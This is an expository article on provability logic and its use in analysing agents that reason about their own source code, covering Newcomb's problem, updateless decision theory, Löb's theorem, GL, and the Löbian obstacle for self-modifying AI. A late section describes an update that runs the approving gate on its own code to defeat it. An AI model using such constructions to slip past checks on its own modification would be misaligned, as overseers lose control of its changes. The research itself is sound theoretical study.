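# Provability Logic and Agents That Reason About Their Own Decisions

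## Agents as programs that read their own source code

Provability logic is a branch of mathematical logic that adds one symbol to the ordinary connectives ("and", "not", "if"), a box meaning "it is provable that". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, logicians have studied it since the early 1970s, mainly to find out what a formal theory of arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. Around 2010, a few researchers in decision theory, the study of what makes one choice better than another, also came to the subject. They were studying computer programs that know their own source code and the source code of the world around them, and that choose an action by proving theorems about what follows from each option. Such a program's choice depends on what it can prove, including what it can prove about its own choice. Provability logic is the mathematics used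 to analyze this circular dependence.

### The agent inside the world

Textbook decision theory usually specifies a list of actions, a list of states the world may be in, and a payoff for each combination, but not how the agent comes to choose an action. Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) models the agent as part of the world. The world is a program that takes no input and returns a number, the payoff. The agent is another program, which the world program calls as a subroutine and which returns a number standing for an action. The agent has the source code of both programs, and there is no randomness or hidden information. Its task is to make the world program return as high a number as possible.

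Call the world U() and the agent A(). The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick brought into print in 1969. Two closed boxes stand in front of you. The first holds $1,000. The second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the second box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Before you arrived, a perfect predictor worked out which you would do, and put the million in the second box only if the prediction was one-boxing. As a program, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing:

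```
def U():
    first_box = 1000
    second_box = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return second_box
    return first_box + second_box
```

The first call to A() is the prediction, and the second is the choice. Both calls run the same code and so return the same number. An agent that one-boxes therefore gets $1,000,000, and an agent that two-boxes gets $1,000. An agent could get $1,001,000 only if the two calls returned different numbers.

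Many philosophers still recommend taking both boxes. They argue that the money is already in place, so two boxes are worth $1,000 more than one whatever the second box holds. Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, turns this argument into a procedure: draw the situation as a graph of causes, cut the agent's action off from everything that causes it, set the action directly, and see what changes as a result. For the program above, that means changing the result of the second call while keeping the result of the first fixed.

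Soares and Fallenstein (2014) object in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this procedure ignores logical constraints that are not causal. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the opponent cooperates with a fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the causal procedure prescribes defection whatever p is, and both programs end up with 1. But p is not independent of the agent's own move, because the two programs cannot do different things.

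One might try to repair the procedure by finding every call to A() in the code of U(), replacing each with the constant 1, running the result, and doing the same with 2. For the program above this works. Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, gives a variant in which it fails. There the predictor runs a different program, which always returns the same output as A() but does not otherwise resemble it. Replacing the visible calls to A() leaves the prediction as it was, and two-boxing looks better again. Nesov concludes that the problem statement should not specify how the world depends on the agent at all. U() has no parameters and its code settles its output. Where the agent's decision makes a difference is something for the agent to work out. (It cannot do so by simply running U(), since U() would call A(), which would run U() again, without end.)

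### Asking about the other action

Suppose that A() returns 1. To know that this is the better choice, the agent has to work out what U() would return if A() returned 2. But A() is a fixed program without input, so its output is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 2 and 2. "A() = 2" is therefore a false mathematical statement rather than a description of another way things might have gone. The agent seems to be asking what would happen if a piece of mathematics were different or, in the words of Soares and Fallenstein, if part of the environment "does something it doesn't".

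Probabilities do not remove the difficulty. Evidential decision theory, the main rival of causal decision theory, ranks each action by its expected payoff given that the agent takes it. An accurate model of a deterministic agent assigns probability zero to every action but one, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. Adding a little uncertainty makes them defined but can make them misleading. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will almost certainly take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, its circuits have been hit, and it should pay a lot for a reset. This expense lowers the best action's expected payoff, even though it has nothing to do with the action's merits.

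Philosophers have a name for conditionals of this kind. A counterfactual whose "if" part is impossible is a counterpossible, and Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles*, a survey of the debate about them, sorts them by the sort of impossibility involved: logical, mathematical, metaphysical or conceptual. For agents the relevant sort is the *counterlogical conditional*, a statement of what would follow if some logically false sentence, such as "this program outputs 2", were true. (Kocurek's finer sorting might put a program's output under mathematics. Writers on decision theory seldom draw that line.)

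The usual semantics for counterfactuals makes all of these trivially true. It counts "if P were so, Q would be so" as true when Q is true in all the possible worlds most similar to ours in which P is true. If P is impossible, there are no such worlds, so there can be no counterexample. "Vacuists" accept this result and explain away the impression that some counterpossibles are false, while "nonvacuists" hold that some are false. As Kocurek notes, "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger" certainly sounds false, although nobody can square the circle. A deliberating agent cannot use vacuism, even if it is the right account of English, because if every payoff would follow from every action not taken, the agent has no basis for comparing its actions.

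### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, starts from an agent with source code S that receives an input X and has to return an output, and asks what follows from S returning Y rather than Z. Some consequences are computational, in that every program that calls S with input X receives Y. Others are logical, in that a program that calls a different but equivalent subroutine also receives Y. The agent has preferences over how a collection of world programs should run, and it returns the output whose computational and logical consequences it expects to be best. The proposal, which Dai's post did not yet name, became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalizes a later version, in which the agent first finds the best policy, a rule assigning an output to every possible input, and then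 applies it to the input it has received. For an agent without inputs, such as A(), a policy is just an action. UDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem because the algorithm's output determines both the prediction and the choice. To judge what follows from an output, the agent consults a "mathematical intuition subroutine", but Dai did not specify how that would work.

Slepnev's agent fills the gap by searching for formal proofs of statements of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u". Understanding what such an agent can and cannot do requires knowing what a proof is and how a proof can be about the program that is searching for it.

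### Arithmetic that describes its own proofs

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, explicit enough that a machine can check whether a list of sentences is a proof. The system used here is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. A few of these axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. The rest are instances of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one such axiom for each property that its language can express.

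A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves about the numbers is true. Every sound system is consistent, since a sentence and its negation are never both true, but a consistent system can have false theorems. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem provides an example. As stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the theorem is that a consistent system with enough elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So if PA is consistent, it cannot refute the sentence "PA is inconsistent", and adding that sentence to PA as an axiom gives a consistent system with a false axiom.

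A theory of numbers can contain a sentence about its own consistency because Gödel found a way to code sentences and proofs as numbers. Each symbol is given a number, and elementary number theory is used to pack a sequence of numbers into a single one. Every sentence then has a code number, and so does every proof, since a proof is a sequence of sentences. Checking a proof becomes a calculation, and "x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y" becomes a formula of arithmetic. Putting "there is an x such that" in front of this formula gives the provability predicate. In provability logic, □P abbreviates the arithmetical sentence stating that PA proves P. With ⊥ for a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1, the consistency of PA is the sentence ¬□⊥. If PA proves P, then PA also proves □P, because the proof can be checked within PA. "If □P, then P" is true for every P, since PA is sound,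 but by Löb's theorem PA proves it only when it already proves P.

The same coding applies to computer programs, whose states are also finite strings of symbols. "A() = 1" and "U() = 1000" abbreviate sentences of arithmetic, so we can reason about them in PA.

A() still needs a way to refer to itself, which it can do by containing instructions for building its own text. It cannot contain a full quoted copy of that text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. For example, take the instruction: Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Carrying it out prints the instruction itself. Programmers call this technique quining, and it gives any program access to its own source code.

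The counterpart for sentences is the diagonal lemma. For any formula F(x) of arithmetic with one free variable, one can mechanically construct a sentence D such that PA proves D ↔ F(the code of D). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on the popular reading of D as "I have property F", because the two sides are different sentences and the lemma guarantees only that they have the same truth value, not the same meaning.

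This is enough to define a very small agent. In Slepnev's slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, the agent is offered chocolate. Let the sentence A be true if the agent answers "yes", and let U be true if it gets the chocolate. The agent gets the chocolate if and only if it answers "yes", so U ↔ A. It answers "yes" if and only if PA proves that "yes" leads to chocolate, so A ↔ □(A → U). Such a pair of sentences exists by the diagonal lemma. PA proves A → U from the terms of the offer, so □(A → U) is true. Therefore A is true, and the agent gets the chocolate.

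If the offer is reversed, so that U ↔ ¬A, a proof of A → U would amount to a proof of ¬A. It would also make the agent answer "yes", and since PA can verify the proof, PA would prove A as well. So if PA is consistent, no such proof exists, and the agent answers "no" and gets the chocolate again. This argument cannot be carried out entirely within PA, because it assumes that PA is consistent.

An ordinary program cannot act on the absence of a proof, because its search never ends if there is no proof to find. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, therefore gives both A() and U() access to a halting oracle, an idealized device that tells whether any given program eventually stops. A search for a proof of P stops exactly if P is provable, so the oracle can also determine whether P is provable, which is all Slepnev uses it for. No computer can implement such an oracle. Soares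 and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, find the idealization forgivable because the aim is to define what choosing the best action means, and a definition does not have to be a program that can run. The practical alternative is to limit the length of proofs, which puts an arbitrary constant into the agent's code.

The oracle's second and more important effect is that an agent whose action depends on a "no" may do something that PA cannot prove it does. When an ordinary program halts, PA can prove its output, because the record of the program's steps can serve as the proof. An oracle's "no" leaves no such record. To confirm that some sentence has no proof, PA would have to prove its own consistency, because an inconsistent system proves everything. Suppose PA proves "A() ≠ 1" and A() then returns 1. Slepnev first wrote that this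 would make the system inconsistent, then changed the word to "unsound" after a reader's correction. PA would have proved a false sentence, but it would be inconsistent only if it also proved "A() = 1", and with an oracle in the agent's code there may be no such proof.

### The "if" of logic and the "if" of deliberation

The arrow in these formulas is the material conditional, so P → Q is true whenever P is false. If A() one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, then "A() = 2" is false, which makes both "A() = 2 → U() = 1000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 0" true. In Slepnev's example, it is also true that if A() two-boxes, Santa Claus appears. Someone deciding whether to two-box needs a different kind of "if", one that makes only the first of these statements true, because two-boxing would bring $1,000.

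An agent that relied on true material conditionals could choose badly without believing anything false. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post describes a world that pays 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An agent that believes "if I take action 1, I get 1" and "if I take action 2, I get 5" takes action 2 and receives 5. The first belief is true because the agent did not take action 1, and the second is true because it took action 2 and received 5.

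Provability is a stricter standard than truth. PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1000000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1000" from the code of U(), without looking into A(). If PA also proved "A() = 2 → U() = 0", it would prove "A() ≠ 2", since U() cannot return both 1000 and 0. So as long as PA cannot prove that the agent will not two-box, the only payoff it can prove for two-boxing is 1000, which is the one a sensible person would name. This is why, as Nesov observed, the consequences of an action not taken look to the agent like a consistent description of a possible world, even though they are not.

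All of this depends on what the agent can prove about its own choice. If PA proves "A() ≠ 2", it also proves every conditional that begins "A() = 2 →", including the one about Santa Claus, so knowing which of these conditionals are provable helps the agent no more than knowing which are true. A provable material conditional is therefore at best a substitute for a counterlogical one, and the question is how well an agent can choose using only provable material conditionals.

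## Löb's theorem and the axioms of provability logic

What an agent can prove about its own choice depends on what PA can prove about provability in PA. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes two ways of saying that a sentence P is provable. "PA ⊢ P" is a claim made from outside PA that some finite PA proof ends in P. □P is a sentence of arithmetic, so it can itself be a line in a PA proof. □P is true exactly when PA ⊢ P, but PA cannot prove every truth about provability.

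### Three conditions on provability

In 1939 David Hilbert and Paul Bernays listed properties of the provability predicate from which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows. Their list was complicated. Martin Löb later reduced it to three conditions, which hold for all sentences P and Q:

- *Necessitation*: if PA ⊢ P, then PA ⊢ □P.
- *Distribution*: PA ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- *Internal necessitation*: PA ⊢ □P → □□P.

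Necessitation holds because PA can verify any given proof. Distribution holds because adding the line Q after a proof of P → Q and a proof of P gives a proof of Q, and PA can prove this in general. Internal necessitation comes from carrying out the argument for necessitation inside PA. It is the hardest to establish because PA must cover all proofs at once instead of verifying a given one.

Necessitation applies only to theorems, so it does not yield the implication P → □P, which would mean that PA proves P if P is true. The sentence ¬□⊥ is a counterexample because it is true but PA does not prove it.

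### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is that if PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P. To prove it, use the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P". PA then proves each of these lines:

```
 1.  ψ ↔ (□ψ → P)               diagonal lemma
 2.  ψ → (□ψ → P)               from 1
 3.  □(ψ → (□ψ → P))            necessitation, from 2
 4.  □ψ → □(□ψ → P)             distribution, from 3
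 5.  □(□ψ → P) → (□□ψ → □P)     distribution
 6.  □ψ → (□□ψ → □P)            from 4 and 5
 7.  □ψ → □□ψ                   internal necessitation
 8.  □ψ → □P                    from 6 and 7
 9.  □P → P                     assumption of the theorem
10.  □ψ → P                     from 8 and 9
11.  ψ                          from 1 and 10
12.  □ψ                         necessitation, from 11
13.  P                          from 10 and 12
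```

Lines 1 to 8 hold for every P and show that if ψ is provable, so is P. The assumption is needed only at line 9, to get from "P is provable" to P. The proof resembles Curry's paradox, in which ordinary reasoning about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then P" seems to establish P, whatever P is. Replacing "true" with "provable" removes the paradox, because PA does not prove □P → P for every P.

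PA trivially proves □P → P for any sentence P that it already proves, such as 2 + 2 = 4. By Löb's theorem, it cannot prove the implication for any other sentence. For example, the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem is a true statement of combinatorics that PA cannot prove, so PA also cannot prove "if PA proves the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, then it is true". That implication is still true, because its "if" part is false.

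PA also proves Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□P → P) → □P, which we call L. By Löb's theorem, it is enough to show that PA proves □L → L. To do this, we assume □L and □(□P → P) in PA and derive □P. Internal necessitation applied to the second assumption gives □□(□P → P). Distribution applied to □L then gives □□P. Distribution applied to □(□P → P) gives □□P → □P, and so □P.

### Henkin's question and Gödel's theorem

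The theorem answers a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence G equivalent to its own unprovability, G ↔ ¬□G, and shown that PA does not prove it, so G is true. Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H equivalent to its own provability, H ↔ □H. The equivalence alone does not seem to settle this, since H could be provable and true or unprovable and false without apparent contradiction. Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves every such sentence. His theorem requires only that PA prove □H → H, which is one half of the equivalence.

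Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case P = ⊥ of Löb's theorem. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA. So if PA proves its own consistency, it proves ⊥ and is inconsistent. Substituting ⊥ for P in L gives a version inside PA, ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, meaning that if PA is consistent, it does not prove that it is.

These results depend on how one defines provability. A Rosser provability predicate counts a sentence as provable only if it has a proof with a smaller code number than any proof of its negation. If PA is consistent, this predicate picks out the same sentences as the ordinary one. But PA proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense, since some number codes a proof of 0 ≠ 1 and PA can check that no smaller number codes a proof of 0 = 1. This gives a reasoner no assurance, because the same calculation would succeed even if PA were inconsistent.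 Nor does it contradict Gödel's theorem, because Rosser predicates do not satisfy all of Löb's conditions. Kurahashi (2025), in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, treats the theorem as a family of results, each with its own conditions and formulation of consistency. For the sentence ¬□⊥, Kurahashi shows that one can replace distribution with two conditions that are together strictly weaker. The first is that if P and Q are provably equivalent, then so are □P and □Q. The second is that □P and □Q together imply □(P ∧ Q).

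### The logic GL

Löb's conditions mention no particular sentences of arithmetic, so it is natural to treat them as a modal logic, a logic of "and", "not", "if" and a box. As it happens, the formula □(□A → A) → □A first appeared as a modal principle in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, did not consider arithmetic at all. Sustained work began in the early 1970s. The resulting logic is GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its axioms are

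- every tautology of propositional logic,
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B),
- □(□A → A) → □A,

and it has two rules: from A and A → B infer B, and from A infer □A.

Internal necessitation, □A → □□A, is not on the list because it follows from the rest. Let B be A ∧ □A. GL proves A → (□B → B), because □B implies □A by distribution, and A and □A together give B. Applying necessitation and distribution to this theorem gives □A → □(□B → B). By Löb's axiom, □(□B → B) implies □B, which implies □□A.

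GL also lacks the principle □A → A, and adding it would make GL inconsistent. If it were an axiom, □⊥ → ⊥ would be a theorem, and so would □(□⊥ → ⊥). Löb's axiom would then give □⊥, and □⊥ → ⊥ would give ⊥. Most logics of knowledge, by contrast, have "if I know A, then A" as a basic axiom. Every arithmetical instance of □A → A is true, since PA is sound, but PA cannot prove all of them, and GL describes only what PA can prove about provability.

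An instance of a formula is the result of replacing each variable with an arithmetical sentence and reading each box as "PA proves". If GL proves a formula, PA proves every instance of it, because PA satisfies Löb's conditions and proves his theorem about itself. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, that GL proves a formula if PA proves every instance of it. If GL does not prove A, then A fails somewhere in a finite tree of "possible worlds". Solovay showed how to imitate the tree with arithmetical sentences, which yields an instance of A that PA does not prove. For example, GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, so there is an arithmetical sentence p for which PA does not prove "PA proves p or PA proves ¬p". PA therefore proves neither p nor ¬p, because if it proved either one, it would also prove the disjunction by necessitation.

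Solovay's theorem lets one reason about PA's proofs without handling code numbers. *A primer on provability logic*, written for researchers who use GL to study agents, points out that this also makes it unnecessary to memorize the axioms, since one can show that GL proves a formula by showing that PA proves all its instances, and vice versa. The primer adds that if GL proves two formulas equivalent, either can replace the other anywhere, including inside boxes. Unlike PA, GL is decidable. A program can determine whether any given formula is a theorem of GL, using memory that grows only polynomially with the formula's length.

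Slepnev's agent with the reversed offer gets chocolate only by not answering "yes". In symbols, A ↔ □(A → U) and U ↔ ¬A. The formula A → ¬A is equivalent to ¬A, so the agent's rule becomes A ↔ □¬A. If □⊥ holds, PA proves everything, including ¬A, so A holds. Conversely, if A holds, then □¬A holds, and □□¬A follows by internal necessitation. Since □¬A is equivalent to A, this gives □A. PA then proves both A and ¬A, so □⊥ holds. The agent therefore answers "yes" if and only if PA is inconsistent, and PA proves this equivalence.

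Dick de Jongh and others showed in 1991 that GL is as exact for many other theories as it is for PA. The theory must include a fairly weak fragment of arithmetic and prove no false sentence of the form "some number passes this check", where the check is a bounded calculation. Results about agents that search for proofs in PA therefore carry over to agents that use many other systems. For the same reason, GL cannot express how those systems differ.

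GL has no quantifiers, so it cannot express "for every number n" or describe how quantifiers interact with provability. For each n, PA proves "n does not code a proof of ⊥" by checking n, but it does not prove "no n codes a proof of ⊥", because that sentence expresses PA's own consistency. V. A. Vardanyan proved in 1986 that no program can list the quantified principles all of whose instances PA proves, so no usable set of axioms could extend GL to capture them all. An agent with finitely many actions and payoffs can do without quantifiers, since "some action" can be written out as "action 1 or action 2 or …". GL still cannot express limits on proof length, because □P means only that P has a proof of some length.

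### Stronger systems

PA cannot prove ¬□⊥, but we can add it as an axiom to get a stronger system, PA+1. By Gödel's theorem, PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency, so we can add that as an axiom to get PA+2, and so on. Each system after PA proves that the previous one is consistent.

GL's single box can describe the whole tower. For any sentence φ, let PA+φ be PA with φ as an additional axiom. PA+φ proves X exactly when PA proves φ → X, so "X is provable in PA+φ" is □(φ → X). The consistency of PA+1 is therefore ¬□(¬□⊥ → ⊥). Since ¬□⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, this simplifies to ¬□□⊥, which means that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. In general, PA+n is PA with the additional axiom ¬□…□⊥, where there are n boxes. All these axioms are true, and each implies those with fewer boxes.

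The same device gives a second proof of Löb's theorem, from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □P → P. Then PA+¬P proves ¬□P. □P is equivalent to □(¬P → ⊥), the statement that PA+¬P is inconsistent, so PA+¬P proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA+¬P is therefore inconsistent, and so PA proves P.

Someone who reasons in PA+1 can infer some sentences, but not all, from the fact that PA proves them. Suppose PA proves that no number has some property that a calculation can check. If a number did have the property, PA would prove that too and be inconsistent. The axiom ¬□⊥ of PA+1 rules this out, so PA+1 proves that the theorem is true if PA proves it. This does not work for every sentence. If PA+1 proved □□⊥ → □⊥, then its axiom ¬□⊥ would give ¬□□⊥, which states the consistency of PA+1, and a consistent PA+1 cannot prove that. To move from □P to P for every P,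 one has to add all the sentences □P → P to PA as axioms. The resulting system allows every step from "PA proves P" to P, but not every step from "this system proves P" to P, because Löb's theorem applies to it as well.

### Reasoners who believe things about their beliefs

Löb's proof uses only his three conditions and one self-referential sentence, so it applies to anything that meets them, including an idealized person. The logician Raymond Smullyan built many of the puzzles in *Forever Undecided* around such people. His *type 4* reasoners believe every tautology and everything that follows from their beliefs by modus ponens. When they believe P, they also believe that they believe P. They also believe that they reason this way. If BP stands for "I believe P", these habits correspond to necessitation, distribution and internal necessitation.

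Smullyan's reasoners often visit an island of knights, who make only true statements, and knaves, who make only false ones. Suppose an ill visitor of type 4 believes "if I believe this medicine will cure me, it will." A native says, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, the medicine will cure you." Let K be "the native is a knight" and C "the medicine will cure me". The visitor now believes K ↔ (BK → C), which is line 1 of Löb's proof, and reasons as follows. Suppose I come to believe K. Then I will believe both BK → C and BK, so I will believe C. And if I believe C, the medicine will cure me. So BK → C. That is what the native said, so the native is a knight. Now I believe K, so the medicine will cure me.

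The visitor started out believing that belief in the medicine would be enough for it to work, and now believes it will work, without having learned anything about it. Smullyan calls reasoners *modest* if they believe P whenever they believe "if I believe P, then P". Löb's theorem shows that every type 4 reasoner who can find a suitable self-referential sentence is modest.

A modest reasoner can still be reliable. *Forever Undecided* calls a reasoner *stable* if he believes P whenever he believes BP. PA is stable because if it proves □P, then □P is true, so it proves P. Löb's theorem limits how much of this reliability PA can itself prove.

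Logics of knowledge face a harder problem. When "if I know P, then P" is an axiom and reasoners know all the axioms, Löb's argument lets them derive any P once they can form self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach (2024) examines modal logics of knowledge and belief for such reasoners, finds that most standard ones are inadequate, and identifies combined logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the problem.

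### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) ran into Löb's theorem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* while trying to describe a program that builds its own successor. They wanted *tiling* agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose a parent program takes an action only after finding a PA proof that it is safe, meaning that it either achieves the goal or changes nothing of importance. One of its possible actions is to build a child that follows the same rule. Write Safe(b) for "action b is safe". The parent can read the child's code and prove

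"if the child does b, then □Safe(b)".

To approve the child, it needs

"if the child does b, then Safe(b)".

The missing step is □Safe(b) → Safe(b). By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only for actions it already proves safe. The parent can therefore take the step for every possible b only if it could itself have proved each one safe, in which case the child's own checking would add nothing.

The obstacle arises in situations that the parent cannot work out in advance, which is where a child program would be most useful. Under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean principle*, the parent should approve the child because of general facts about how it chooses, without having to predict what it will do. Yet the parent cannot prove that the child is safe, even though both programs use a sound system and the child's proofs are as good as the parent's. A single agent that plans to act tomorrow on whatever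 it proves tomorrow faces the same obstacle.

It helps if the child supplies a proof that b is safe, because the parent can then check it line by line and obtain its own proof of Safe(b). Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes something similar for programs that modify themselves. Each modification must come with a proof, so that one can prove properties of the whole system despite the changes. The drawback is that a proof checker must stay in place. If a modification replaces the checker with an equally strong one, one again needs a reason to trust the new checker's approvals.

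Another option is to loosen the standard and let the agent do b if b is acceptable, where "acceptable" means "safe, or provably acceptable": Acc(b) ↔ (Safe(b) ∨ □Acc(b)). The agent would then approve every action, even though the definition seems to require any chain of proofs to end in a proof of safety. PA proves □Acc(b) → Acc(b) directly from the definition, so by Löb's theorem it proves Acc(b) for every b. Like Henkin's sentence, Acc(b) is provable because of its form alone.

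### Ways around it and what they cost

The parent can use a stronger system than the child. If the parent's system has every sentence □P → P as an axiom, the parent can approve a child that reasons in PA. But the child then has to build a still weaker grandchild, and each generation can prove less than the one before. Starting with a stronger system delays the end of this sequence but doesn't prevent it. This is true even if the systems are numbered with infinite ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

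Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried reversing the tower. They used theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, all containing PA, and gave each Tₙ the axioms "if Tₙ₊₁ proves P, then P". No generation then has to be weaker than PA, but in this simple form the theories are inconsistent. Raising every index by one turns a T₀ proof into a T₁ proof, and T₀ can verify this. So T₀ proves "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every P, and by Löb's theorem it proves every P.

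The repair makes the axioms of Tₙ apply only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZF is consistent, PA can prove this condition for each particular n, so every theory can use its axioms. PA cannot prove the condition for all n, which blocks the argument that raises the indices. The resulting theories are consistent, but T₀ together with "ZF is consistent" could raise the indices again and prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem that combination is inconsistent, so T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. An agent reasoning in T₀ can approve its successors, but its ability to do so depends on a false belief about set theory.

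Another of their constructions uses a constant k for an unspecified natural number. The axioms state that if k is positive and the system proves P, then P holds with k − 1 in place of k. These axioms are true for every value of k, so the system is consistent. Parent and child can now use the same system. When the child proves an action safe for k steps, the parent concludes that it is safe for at least k − 1. Someone outside the system who knows that k can be arbitrarily large can infer that the agents are safe for any number of steps. The agents cannot even prove that k is positive, and it is unclear what k would mean to them.

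The essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that a purely syntactic system, one that only manipulates sentences, is a poor model of how an agent situated in the world reasons, and that the difficulties disappear once the model is corrected. But an agent with a richer notion of meaning still needs some rule for getting from "my successor concluded P" to P. If its beliefs satisfy Löb's conditions and it can form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies to it whatever its sentences mean.

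Probabilistic reasoning is more promising. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for it, but he did not prove that agents reasoning this way would approve their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to prove this for agents that maximize expected payoff using updateless decision theory. They say an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance.

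The proof is short for the version of UDT that selects a whole policy at once. If payoffs depend only on outward behavior, rewriting oneself to do something is worth exactly as much as doing it, so no policy that involves self-modification can be strictly better than every policy without it. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single computation settles every choice in advance. The agent has no later reasoning to trust, so the Vingean principle is not met.

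The version of UDT that selects one response at a time still has later reasoning that it needs to trust, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then tells it that this is the second time and asks again. Green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and anything else pays nothing. An agent that expects its other self to press red will press red too, and would do better to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues can prove trust for this version by assuming that such failures do not occur. They call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good, and they go on to look for assumptions that would require the agent to reason about those decisions. The assumption largely takes the place of the proof that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's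 agents lacked.

In recent work on self-improving AI, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit that does not involve an agent's trust in its own proofs. They consider a gate, a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update, and ask whether it could accept all improvements and nothing else. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0 and scores 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. An update can use quining to run the gate on its own code, then output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. A randomized gate that errs with probability at most one third is also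 impossible.

A gate that accepts an update only if a limited search finds a PA proof of improvement makes a different mistake: it has to reject some good updates, though it never accepts a bad one, because PA is sound. The Löbian obstacle would still prevent an agent reasoning in PA from proving in general that every update that passes such a gate is an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be exact if improvement means a better score on tests of limited length and there are only finitely many proposals, since it can then run every test. Such a gate is only as good as its tests, and Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates that each raise the limited score and lower the true one.

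## Solving self-referential sentences: fixed points and Kripke models

Gödel's sentence satisfies G ↔ ¬□G, Henkin's satisfies H ↔ □H, and the agent that gets chocolate only by not answering "yes" satisfies A ↔ □¬A. Each equivalence relates a sentence to a formula about the provability of that sentence or its negation, so we can treat it as an equation with the sentence as the unknown. If the unknown occurs only inside boxes, the equation has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, and there is a simple way to calculate it. We can then use a small table to work out what a program does when it consults proofs about itself.

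### Existence and uniqueness

A formula is *modalized* in p if p occurs only inside boxes. For example, ¬□p and q ∧ □(p → q) are modalized in p, but p ∧ □p is not, because its first p is outside the box. Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, equivalently defines a formula modalized in p as one built only from boxed formulas and variables other than p, using ordinary connectives such as "and" and "not". The truth of such a formula therefore depends on what is provable about p, not directly on whether p is true.

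Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the *fixed point theorem* in the mid-1970s. It states that if φ(p) is modalized in p, then there is a formula H such that

GL ⊢ H ↔ φ(H),

where H does not contain p and has no variables that φ(p) lacks. H is a *fixed point* of φ(p). If p is the only variable in φ(p), then H has no variables at all and consists of ⊥, boxes and connectives. The fixed point of ¬□p, for example, is ¬□⊥, so any sentence that is provably equivalent to its own unprovability is provably equivalent to the consistency of PA. In this sense, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, self-reference is "not really necessary".

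The solution is also unique, and Löb's theorem gives a short proof. Suppose PA proves both p ↔ φ(p) and p′ ↔ φ(p′). Reasoning in PA, assume □(p ↔ p′). Then replacing p with p′ inside a box doesn't change whether the boxed formula is true. Since p occurs only inside boxes in φ(p), it follows that φ(p) ↔ φ(p′), and so p ↔ p′. PA therefore proves □(p ↔ p′) → (p ↔ p′), and by Löb's theorem it proves p ↔ p′.

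In this proof, p and p′ can be any sentences of arithmetic, including ones that no formula of GL expresses. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) relies on this to analyze programs that read each other's source code. If PA proves that a program's output satisfies a modalized equation, then the equation determines the output, regardless of the programming language, the coding of sentences as numbers or the quining method.

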